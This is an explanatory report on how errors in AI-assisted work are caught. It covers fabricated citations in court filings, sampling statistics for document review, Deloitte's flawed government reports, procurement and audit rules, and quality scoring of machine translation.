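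The result is fair to a firm whose AI lead ignored its rules, but it gives other firms a mixed incentive. A firm can prove fairly easily that it has a policy and a training course, although neither prevented the errors here. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court saw no use in ordering more AI training for Rollo, because he already led it at his firm. A court that wanted to reward effective review could also ask how many planted errors a firm's reviewers had caught.

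### Reading a brief without opening the cases

A lawyer can read a whole brief attentively and still miss every false citation in it. In *Lexos v. Overstock* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), a local lawyer received drafts from his Texas colleagues on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments, but he didn't check the quotations or citations because none of them caught his attention.

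In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), the judge's staff found the errors in a memorandum written by a new lawyer. A senior lawyer in the same office had asked local co-counsel, also a senior lawyer, to sign and file it, but neither of them had read the cases it cited.

When AI corrects a draft, the new version needs its own review because it can also contain errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with the chatbot Claude. A law clerk caught some invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000.

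Courts punish these failures very unevenly:

- In August 2026 Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a Delaware lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review, and warned that further mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.
- Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that another Delaware federal judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute.
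- In Massachusetts, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case after three faulty filings and ordered him or her to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

Judges' offices have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, misidentified the parties and included invented excerpts of legislation. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. In October 2026 a federal appeals court removed the judge from the case.

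Opposing lawyers found the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell and Leiske filings. They make good second reviewers because they know the subject, read closely and benefit from the mistakes they find. Most AI-drafted work has no such reader. The invented firm's clients, for example, probably ask for contract summaries so they don't have to read the contracts.

### Why a count of cases gives no error rate

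Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known public database of AI hallucinations in court. Vaquill AI, a legal technology vendor, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

We can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. 2,184 faulty filings would be about 2% of 100,000 filings, but only about 0.02% of 10 million.

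The first number is incomplete too. Charlotin's database covers only cases where a court dealt with hallucinated content in a decision, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't track all false citations or all use of AI in filings, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those a lawyer quietly corrected before the judge ruled. It also relies partly on people sending in examples.

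National lists suggest how much any one collection may miss. Charlotin had counted 173 cases in Canada in June 2026, according to The Straits Times. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026) reports that a separate Canadian database had 284 decisions by 4 November. In Britain, Charlotin had 59 cases in June, and the tracker Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 in October. Some of the difference comes from the later dates, and the British tracker also includes suspected cases.

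The cases on these lists are also not typical of law firms' work. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by LawDistrict in which people without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the US cases and 83% of the Canadian ones. Of the 3,609 errors LawDistrict examined, 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresentations are probably undercounted because they are harder to spot.

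Even the trend is uncertain. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and concludes that the problem is accelerating. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports could be right if cases peaked early in the year.

The use of AI has also grown, so the number of cases could rise while the error rate falls. Brinsa cites Stanford researchers who looked for signs of AI assistance in complaints that lawyers filed in Santa Clara County, California. They estimate that the share rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. That estimate is fragile, though, because changing a single setting in the detection software moved the share it flagged in one sample from roughly 10% to roughly 98%.

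A controlled test can produce an error rate because the researchers know how many questions they asked. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates apply to the tools and questions tested, and vendors may have improved their products since.

### How software sorts documents for a lawsuit

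In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Lawyers traditionally picked keywords and read whatever the search returned, and many overestimated how well this worked. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a keyword search of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

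Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses examples instead of keywords. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or not, and the software learns which features go with relevance and ranks the rest by likely relevance. In many systems, the lawyer then reads the highest-ranked documents and the software learns from her decisions. This repeats until few relevant documents turn up. Lawyers read the remaining documents only if they are included in a test sample.

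This is a form of selective review that uses a relevance score instead of a confidence score. As with the invented firm's unread summaries, the lawyers need to know how many mistakes are left in the part that nobody reads.

### Precision, recall and the elusion test

Lawyers use three measures to judge such a search:

- **Precision** is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.
- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the software selected.
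- **Elusion** is the share of the documents set aside that are in fact relevant.

Suppose software selects 100,000 documents out of a million, and lawyers read all 100,000 and find 80,000 relevant. Precision is 80%. To calculate recall, the lawyers also need to know how many relevant documents are among the 900,000 that the software did not select.

An elusion test estimates that number from a random sample. If a lawyer reads 2,400 of the 900,000 and finds 24 relevant, elusion is 1%, so the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents:

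| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Set aside | about 9,000 | about 891,000 | 900,000 |
| All documents | about 89,000 | about 911,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall = 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 9,000) = about 90%

The estimate of how many documents were missed is uncertain because it is based on only 24 documents. The 95% range for elusion is about 0.64% to 1.49%, or 5,800 to 13,400 missed documents, which puts recall between roughly 86% and 93%.

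A low elusion rate doesn't by itself mean the search went well. Suppose that in another case the software found only 1,000 relevant documents and set aside 900,000, again with 1% elusion. It missed about 9,000 relevant documents, so its recall was just 10%, even though the vendor could truthfully say that 99% of the documents it set aside were irrelevant.

This problem arose in 2013 in the *Biomet* litigation over hip implants. Biomet first used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, then applied TAR only to those. Its samples suggested that 0.55% to 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant, compared with only 1.37% to 2.47% of the original collection. Using the midpoints, the keywords had excluded about 40% of the relevant documents before the software started. The court still let Biomet continue, because starting again would have cost a great deal for a modest expected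 gain.

Like any random sample, an elusion test is also unlikely to find one crucial email. In the example, the chance is about 0.3%.

### Protocols that courts have accepted

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails, Judge Andrew Peck became the first US judge to approve technology-assisted review (TAR) in a published opinion. Lawyers would train the software in seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each, and then check a random sample of 2,399 documents from those it had set aside as irrelevant. The defendants also wanted to limit their production to the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, but Peck refused to accept a cutoff before anyone had seen how many relevant documents lay below it.

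The plaintiffs objected that the protocol set no standard for what counted as a reliable result. Peck thought the objection was premature, since the parties could argue about the results once they had them. That left room for negotiation, but the defendants could spend heavily on a review without knowing whether the court would find it adequate.

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck wrote that it was settled law that courts would let a party use TAR if it wanted to. Parties still disagreed about whether the side using the software had to show its opponent the documents used to train it, including irrelevant ones. Peck observed that disclosing them mattered less with systems that keep learning throughout the review. The opponent could instead check an estimate of recall, gaps in the documents it received, or a sample of the documents marked irrelevant. He also warned against holding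 TAR to a higher standard than keywords or human review, because parties would then avoid it.

Some evidence supported his warning. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared the two methods on five search tasks from a US government research programme. The technology-assisted searches averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for human reviewers. Experts ran the technology-assisted searches, so ordinary firms may have had worse results.

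In the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation, a 2018 order that Grossman helped to develop as special master went further. After a TAR review, an expert on the case had to check three random samples, 3,000 documents in all, without knowing which sample a document came from or how anyone had marked it before. Applied to the earlier example, with invented results, the check could look like this:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Expert finds relevant | Projected total |
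|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 80,000 | 500 | 475 | 76,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Software set aside | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Recall is now 76,000 ÷ 87,000, or about 87%. The elusion test gave 90% because it counted all 80,000 documents the reviewers had marked relevant as correct, and left out relevant documents they had read and rejected. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol therefore tests the reviewers' decisions as well as the software's.

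The order treated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as a pass mark. A lower figure might be acceptable, or a higher one inadequate, depending on how many documents the review had missed and what was in them. That seems sensible. If the 20 relevant documents in the last sample are copies of emails that the other side already has, missing them did little harm, but if one of them describes a price-fixing meeting, the lawyers should search for others like it.

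### Disputes over sample size

The sample size of 2,399 in *Da Silva Moore* comes from a standard formula for estimating a share to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin applies to the share of documents, but parties can easily mistake it for the accuracy of the recall figure. Two percentage points of 900,000 documents is 18,000, twice as many as the software missed in the example.

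The formula assumes the worst case, in which about half of the documents are relevant. When only 1% are relevant, the margin is about 0.4 points, which is still wide compared with an elusion rate of 1%. The precision of the recall estimate depends mostly on the number of relevant documents in the sample, which is only 24.

A larger sample narrows the range slowly. To estimate the number of missed documents to within 10%, the lawyers would need to find about 384 relevant ones in the sample, so they would have to read about 38,400 documents. Recall would then be between about 89% and 91%. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take 640 hours instead of 40.

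A bigger sample would be a poor use of money in most lawsuits. If the parties would accept any recall above 75%, a range of 86% to 93% is already precise enough. A bigger sample makes sense when the range includes the lowest recall they would accept, or when relevant documents are so rare that a sample of 2,400 would contain only two or three.

### When reviewers disagree about relevance

Measuring recall requires labeling every document as either relevant or not, but lawyers often disagree about which documents are relevant. In 2010 Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a large merger investigation. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both marked only about 28%. The teams agreed more often on the collection as a whole, mainly because most documents were plainly irrelevant.

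Such differences matter a great deal in an elusion test, where relevant documents are rare. Suppose the reviewer in the example recognises all 24 relevant documents but also marks 1% of the irrelevant ones, another 24 documents, as relevant. Her estimate of the missed documents doubles to 18,000, and estimated recall falls from 90% to 82%. If she instead overlooks eight of the 24 relevant documents, estimated recall rises to 93%. Either shift is about as large as the uncertainty from sampling, but the reported range does not account for it.

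A second lawyer can quickly recheck the few dozen documents marked relevant, but that won't reveal relevant documents that were missed. A lawyer working for the side that ran the search also has a reason to mark doubtful documents irrelevant, because that raises recall. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol limits this temptation by hiding each document's origin from the expert.

### Document review with generative AI

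A language model can sort documents from written instructions, such as "mark any email that discusses prices with a competitor", without first learning from thousands of examples. It can also give a reason for each decision. EY's *Why AI document review works best with humans side by side* presents this as an advance over earlier software, but warns that a model may invent a plausible connection between unrelated facts. If nobody reviews its decisions, the model could mark documents inconsistently, or lawyers could disclose documents the client was entitled to withhold.

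In an EY poll, 89% of corporate legal and compliance decision-makers reported some hesitation about AI tools, citing legal or security risks, doubts about quality or a fear of losing control. EY recommends that people check the model's output and use what they find to refine its instructions. Because EY gives no target for recall or sample size, and sells advice in this field, its case for combining people with AI is better read as a description of current practice than as proof that the combination works.

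The elusion test works just as well for a language model, because it measures how many relevant documents are left in the discarded pile, however the software sorted them. But lawyers who refine the model's instructions on one sample need a new sample for the final test, as they would when setting a confidence threshold.

If the vendor updates the model after it has sorted 400,000 documents, the lawyers should either have the new version sort those again or test the documents sorted before and after the update separately. They should also hide the model's reasons from the person who checks the sample, so that the reasons don't sway her.

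Before the client hands over the 80,000 relevant documents, its lawyers have to remove any that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. As with filing a brief, a single mistake can do serious damage, so a low average error rate isn't enough. The lawyers can use software to flag every message to or from a lawyer, read each flagged message, and then sample the rest for privileged documents the software missed. Many also ask the court for an order under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), which lets a party disclose a privileged document in the case without giving up the privilege, although the other side may already have read the document.

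## How do accounting and consulting firms check AI work?

Accounting and consulting firms generally say they test AI tools before staff use them, have people review the output, and have a partner sign off on the result. They publish very little about how many errors these checks catch. Some of the most detailed public evidence is in letters the Australian government released about a flawed report Deloitte wrote in 2025.

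### How Deloitte used AI in its Australian report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte had to compare the software with the law and government policy.

A letter from Deloitte, released by the Department of Finance (2025), describes how the firm used AI. Deloitte first gave the client a proposal that set out the tools, the risks and how it would limit those risks. After an internal assessment, the client agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool that analysed computer code and ran on the client's own systems.

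Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations from a list of sources. It called both jobs "publishing related" and did them with ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own platform, which ran on two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Deloitte later acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use, according to a letter from the client released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

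Deloitte traced the errors to the two publishing jobs, but that doesn't show that the code analysis was right. Anyone with a library catalogue can discover that a book doesn't exist, while few outsiders could check Deloitte's conclusions about the government's software.

### What went wrong

On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the final report, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of suspect references that a welfare academic had noticed. The report cited one book six times, with various page numbers, and attributed it to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had never written it. It also attributed a second book to her that she hadn't written, and cited an article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title.

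Five days later the journalist reported a more serious error. The report quoted two sentences from a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about a welfare debt, and gave the paragraph numbers. The court's orders contained neither the sentences nor those paragraphs. In three places the report also gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte's account of its process helps explain the false references. When someone asks a language model to fill in the missing details of a citation, it can easily invent a plausible title or page range. Newer models probably do this less often, but such requests still make it more likely.

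The origin of the false quotation is less clear. Deloitte wrote that its team had given the AI a "prepared summary" of the case to shorten. The AI may have invented the quotation, or the summary may already have contained it. If the summary contained it, a reviewer could have found the error only by checking the court's orders, not by comparing the shortened version with the summary.

### How Deloitte's explanation changed

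Deloitte first responded, on the day of the enquiry, by drafting a press statement saying that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It also assured the client in writing that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. This was wrong, because the false quotation was in the body of the report. Deloitte had done its review in a few hours to answer a journalist, and had evidently checked only the references the journalist had asked about.

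On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that AI had caused errors in the citations and that a further review had found more inaccurate output. It also said it had told its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, about the nature and cause of the errors. The client disputed this in its letter of 8 September, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references" but had never mentioned AI as the cause.

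The same letter asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte did so, according to evidence from the finance department described in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release by the Australian Greens (2025). The department also said it had learned of the errors from the media.

Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected report on 26 September. Deloitte had fixed the citations, revised the summary of *Amato* and added the agreed use of AI for code analysis to the description of its methods. But the report's web page, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records that another corrected version replaced this one on 3 February 2026. The page doesn't list the changes,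 so they may have been small.

### What the letters leave unknown about the review

Deloitte gave two different accounts of how it reviewed the work before delivery. In its letter of 2 September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology to the client on 14 October, Deloitte Australia's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025).

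Both statements could be true if somebody looked at the output but did less than Deloitte's rules required. The firm trains its staff to check all AI output against source materials. A reviewer who did that would have looked for Crawford's supposed book and failed to find it.

The letters omit who did the review, which sources the reviewer opened, how long the review took and how many errors the reviewer corrected. They also omit whether the partner in charge checked any citations or knew that the team had used AI for them. Deloitte's account to the Department of Finance isn't enough on its own to tell whether the firm needs a better procedure or only needs people to follow the one it has. A review record of the kind described earlier would answer that question.

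The client also had a chance to find the errors. On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, it sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, included in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Most were broken web links in footnotes, so someone had clicked on the links. This check couldn't expose the invented books and articles because they had no links.

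### Did the findings still stand?

Deloitte has maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the technical findings, which drew on the software itself, interviews and internal documents. A fault that a consultant found by reading the code would still be there even if another part of the report cited an invented law book.

The claim is harder to accept for the legal discussion. A report on whether software complies with the law relies partly on court decisions, and this one attributed a legal principle to a judge who had not stated it in those orders. The principle may still be correct, but the reader needs a real authority for it.

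The replacement references also raise doubt about whether Deloitte's team used those sources from the start. Deloitte replaced all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book, which pointed to different pages, with one chapter she had written with two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. It replaced the Adams article, supposedly about social security, with one about the office of Australia's information commissioner. Either the AI badly garbled the references to these sources, or the team found them afterwards, in which case they show only that relevant work exists. The original source list that the team gave the AI would show which happened, but it isn't among the released letters.

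The dispute about Carney's article shows how much judgment such a check can require. Carney objected that Deloitte had cited the article to support a recommendation, although it argued against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte replied that Carney was criticising inflexible, one-size-fits-all systems, and that the modular software it recommended would allow more human assessment. The reply is reasonable, but a reviewer would have to read the article to evaluate it.

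### Would a sample of citations have been enough?

The documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include a line-by-line check of the citations, apparently by the department's own staff. In the part on the final report, 46 of the 140 entries (33%) are marked "Review required".

In about 20 of the 46 entries, the checker couldn't find the source or concluded that it didn't exist. Many of the others had small faults, such as a missing co-author or a link to an old version of a policy. The checker marked some entries for review only because the source recommends a different citation format, so counting all 46 doesn't give an error rate in the sense used so far.

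Eleven entries cited the works that the journalist had first asked about. A random sample would have had a good chance of including one of them, but not of including the *Amato* citation:

| Citations sampled | Chance of including at least one of the 11 | Chance of including *Amato* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 7% |
| 20 | 83% | 14% |
| 30 | 94% | 21% |
| All 140 | 100% | 100% |

A partner who looked up 20 random citations would therefore probably have found a book or article that didn't exist under the title given. That should have been enough to stop the report, but correcting it would have required checking the other citations too, because most of the false ones would have been outside the sample.

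Checking all 140 citations at five minutes each would have taken less than 12 hours, and most invented works would take less than five minutes to expose. For a report that cost A$440,000, it makes little sense to check only a sample of citations before delivery, except as a quick test of whether somebody else has already checked them.

The department's list also shows that careful people miss errors. The report gave the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report five times. The checker marked the error for review three times but passed it as accurate twice. Relying on a single pass would have left some of these errors in, though five entries are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

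"Accurate" also seems to mean only that the source exists and the details match. For a book on why people obey the law, the checker linked to the publisher's web page, which isn't enough to tell whether the book supports Deloitte's sentence. Checking this for all 140 entries would take days. A firm could reasonably confirm that every source exists, compare every quotation with the original, and read a sample of the sources to see whether they support the text, starting with those behind the main recommendations.

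### Deloitte's Canadian report and the EY and KPMG withdrawals

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan by Deloitte to address its shortage of doctors and nurses. The province had paid almost C$1.6 million for it. In November, the news outlet The Independent reported that the plan cited papers that didn't exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a false reference that listed the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author with six other people, only three of whom she had worked with.

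Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the plan, only "to support a small number of research citations", and that the corrections did not affect its findings. But The Independent found that the plan had based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on made-up papers. If an invented paper supplies a cost or a success rate, somebody has to find a real figure and repeat the calculation as well as correct the footnote.

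Sampling may also have worked less well here if Deloitte is right that few citations were false. For example, if four of 400 references were false, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 81% of the time.

The province had already had a similar problem with its education plan. The plan's writers said that someone in government had probably introduced the AI errors after they submitted their draft. *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (Brake, 2026) reports that the education department later appeared to confirm this. If so, the writers could have checked every reference and still had their names on a faulty report, so the final check has to come after all edits, including those made by the client.

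EY Canada also withdrew a study in May 2026, and KPMG withdrew a paper that June. GPTZero, which found the problems in both, sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, so it benefits from the publicity. That is a reason to check its claims rather than dismiss them. Anyone can confirm whether a cited source exists, whereas a detector's classification of a passage as AI-generated is much weaker evidence.

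Different errors call for different checks:

| Error | Check that would find it | Would sampling citations be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented book or paper | Search for the title in a catalogue or the journal | Only to show that the problem exists |
| Real researcher named on a false paper | Same search, or ask the researcher | Only to show that the problem exists |
| False quotation from *Amato* | Search the court's orders for the words | Probably not |
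| Real article that may not support the claim | Read the article | Only if the checker reads the source |
| Invented paper behind a cost estimate | Trace each input of the calculation to its source | No, every important input needs a check |
| EY's US$200bn error, mentioned earlier | Compare the figure with what one would expect | No, the check starts from the figure |

Checking references requires no special technology. Most of the checks are routine in academic publishing and legal work, though people often skip them there too.

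### How governments changed their contracts

The Australian government had begun to address AI in its contracts before the Deloitte errors came out. *Legal update no. 327*, from the government's legal service, AGS, describes optional model clauses published in March 2025 for suppliers that may use AI to provide services. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that the government then announced that suppliers on its two main panels for consultants and contractors would have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The government also planned a clause making suppliers fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use generative AI.

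Standard forms for the panels now require the agency either to refuse AI altogether or to consent to it, according to an email from the Department of Finance to suppliers. If the agency consents, the supplier has to describe which systems it will use, for what and to what extent. Under the contract, the supplier may use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of their use.

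The Department of Finance's current guide to the consultancy panel, the *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), includes the same choice. It tells agencies to consider that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

These clauses would have helped with part of the Deloitte case, because the firm would have had to disclose the two publishing jobs and the client could have asked for the records. But the email doesn't specify how thorough the quality checks must be. Deloitte believed that its staff had reviewed the output, so it might well have declared that it complied. A stronger clause would require the supplier to open every cited source and give the client a list of who checked each one.

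The Department of Finance also recommends paying consultants in stages as they deliver the work, which gives the client more bargaining power than paying everything in advance. In Deloitte's case, the sum repaid was the final instalment, which depended on a report of professional quality.

Since 17 November 2025, Australian agencies have also had to consider a supplier's ethical conduct when they award contracts, according to the Department of Finance's briefing *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). The briefing notes that three reports to the Senate on consultancy contracts listed no breaches of the government's code for suppliers. Those reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, so a contract the size of Deloitte's would not appear in them.

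In December 2025 the finance department was reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

Newfoundland and Labrador acted faster, adding AI provisions to its standard contracts ten days after The Independent's report. It introduced new forms in January 2026. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the province may refuse or change that use. The minister responsible told Brake that the province may also audit it. An audit right is more useful than a declaration if the province uses it and the supplier has kept records to audit.

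The accounting profession's own oversight has been less effective in this case. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the provincial accounting body opened an investigation of Deloitte, but by August 2026 had concluded that it could not investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that had produced the plan. An accounting firm's consultants often don't answer to the same regulators as its auditors, though clients may assume they do.

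### How firms say they check AI

Large accounting firms describe broadly similar controls. They sort uses of AI by risk and require more review for the riskier ones. They test a tool before releasing it to staff and later test samples of its output. The partner in charge of a job remains responsible for the result.

Sorting tasks by risk is sensible, but Deloitte's experience shows how easily a task can end up in the wrong group. Its team treated the code analysis as a serious use of AI that needed a proposal and the client's consent. It treated the citations as formatting, even though the AI could change the title of a source or the words of a judge. A better test of risk is whether the AI can alter anything the reader will rely on, as it can when it completes a citation but not when it only changes the font.

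Before releasing an AI tool, a firm can test it on finished work for which it knows the right answers, such as leases that auditors have already read. The result applies only to that task, so if staff can type any request into the tool, the firm can't have tested every use. Deloitte told the finance department that MyAssist was "enterprise grade" and kept client information confidential, but a secure platform can invent a reference as easily as a public one.

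After release, the firm can sample the tool's output as described earlier, for example by having a person reread a random set of leases every month and after each update.

A partner who signs off on a long report rarely opens every source behind it, so the reliability of her approval depends on the checks her staff did and what she asked them about the report. In the Deloitte case, the partner could usefully have asked who had looked up the references and where the list was.

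### What audit rules require

Firms that do both auditing and consulting must follow stricter rules when they audit a company's accounts, whether or not they use AI.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) makes the engagement partner responsible for supervising the audit, though the partner can share that work with experienced colleagues. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team did the work, recorded it, met its objectives and reached conclusions that the results support. The amount of supervision depends partly on the risk of a material misstatement and on the knowledge and skill of the person doing the work. An AI tool isn't a member of the team in this sense, so the person who uses its output is responsible for it.

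The International Standards on Auditing, on which the UK's standards are based, have similar rules. ISA 220, on managing the quality of an audit, requires the partner to review the records of significant matters and judgments. Its guidance also names automation bias as a threat to an auditor's judgment. Professional rules rarely name this bias, and the trials with trained physicians showed that naming it doesn't prevent it.

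Both sets of rules also require records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must show who did the work and who reviewed it, with dates. Under the international standard, ISA 230, it must also show the extent of the review.

These rules require more than a bare approval, but they could let a team discard the AI's first version. ISA 230 doesn't require auditors to keep superseded drafts, and the team could treat that version as one. A later inspector would need it to see what the reviewer corrected.

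The international standard ISQM 1 sets quality management rules for the whole firm. A firm has to identify risks to the quality of its work, including those from the technology it uses, respond to them and monitor whether its responses work. It also has to inspect completed jobs regularly, covering each engagement partner over a cycle it sets, and evaluate its quality management system at least once a year. ISQM 1 covers audits and other assurance work, but not ordinary consulting.

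The PCAOB's quality control standard, QC 1000, would require firms that audit US-listed companies to evaluate their quality control every year and report the result to the PCAOB. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2024 and in August 2025 postponed its start by a year, to 15 December 2026. Until then, firms follow older standards that the PCAOB took over from the accounting profession in 2003.

An annual evaluation should lead a firm to examine whether its AI checks worked in practice. Clients won't learn the result from the evaluation alone, because a firm's report to its regulator doesn't have to include an error rate for each tool.

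### What regulators have found

The UK's Financial Reporting Council published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance discusses an example of a hypothetical AI tool and explains what auditors should document about such tools. Auditors don't have to explain every step inside a model, but they need to understand the tool well enough to judge whether it suits the task.

On the same day, the regulator published a review of how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The firms had procedures for testing and approving a tool before audit teams could use it, but they generally did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

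In 2024, PCAOB staff spoke to audit firms about generative AI. The firms said that they used it mainly for administration and research, and that the people using it remained responsible for their work. Their use of AI was still limited at the time, and the conversations don't measure how well anyone reviewed the output.

Surveys don't fill this gap. Macabacus published one in September 2026, but it sells review tools, and the survey's results are self-reported. A finance team may mistakenly believe that it catches most AI errors, as Deloitte's team presumably did when it delivered its report.

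The firms could provide better evidence without revealing client information. A firm that retests a tool every month already knows how many outputs it checked and how many were wrong. It could publish those two numbers for each kind of task, along with the share of planted errors its reviewers found. Firms have understandable reasons not to, since competitors could quote the numbers and claimants could use them in court. But a client can ask for the numbers privately before paying for AI-assisted work, and treat a refusal as a reason to check the citations itself.

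## What do translation and clinical notes show?

Translation agencies were correcting machine drafts long before consultants began using ChatGPT, and they have common methods for editing a draft and for scoring a sample of the edited text. Clinics that use AI to write up consultations mostly rely on the clinician who saw the patient to correct and sign the note.

### Light and full post-editing

Post-editing is translators' term for correcting a machine's draft. The standard ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full post-editing and for the people who do it. Full post-editing should make the text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing only makes it understandable.

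Agencies match the edit to the use of the text because a full edit takes longer and many texts don't need one. The content agency greatcontent's help page *What is the difference between light and full post editing* recommends a light edit for texts that are urgent or for internal use, and a full edit for texts that will leave the company. A law firm with 300 German emails could order light edits of all 300 to find the ten that matter, then full edits of those ten for the court.

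Lightly editing a machine translation is risky when a sentence is clear but wrong. If the machine turns 90 days' notice into 30, an editor who checks only that the text makes sense has no reason to look at the original. The translation's use can also change later, for example when a lawyer forwards the lightly edited text to a client.

ISO is revising the standard. In *ISO 18587*, an article for the UK's association of translation companies, Crossley explains that the new version will give more weight to the customer's requirements and to risk, and will help project managers decide whether a text suits machine translation. The draft, ISO's *Translation services — Post-editing of non-human translation output*, has a broader title than the 2017 edition. Crossley expected publication in October 2026, but the German version, DIN's *Translation services* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November.

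### Scoring a sample with MQM

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used system for scoring translations. It came out of EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), and it has a standard list of error types that scorers can shorten or extend. A scorer marks each error, assigns it a type such as accuracy or terminology, and rates its severity. The suggested MQM weights are 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, according to *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024).

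*XToM* (2025), which used MQM to check translated test questions, gives a formula for the overall score. With a maximum of 100, it amounts to:

Score = (1 − penalty points ÷ words checked) × 100

Suppose an agency translates a contract of 20,000 words, checks 1,000 of them, and has agreed a pass mark of 98 with the client:

| Error found | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumsy phrases | Minor | 2 |
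| Two different words for "tenant" | Minor | 1 |
| Wrong payment deadline | Major | 5 |
| "May not terminate" translated as "may terminate" | Critical | 10 |
| Total | | 18 |

The score is 98.2, so the contract passes even though one clause means the opposite of the original. A stricter scheme fails any text with a critical error, whatever its score. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied both schemes to three language models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. On the harder of the two texts, six translations with scores between 87 and 94 would have passed on score alone but failed under the stricter scheme.

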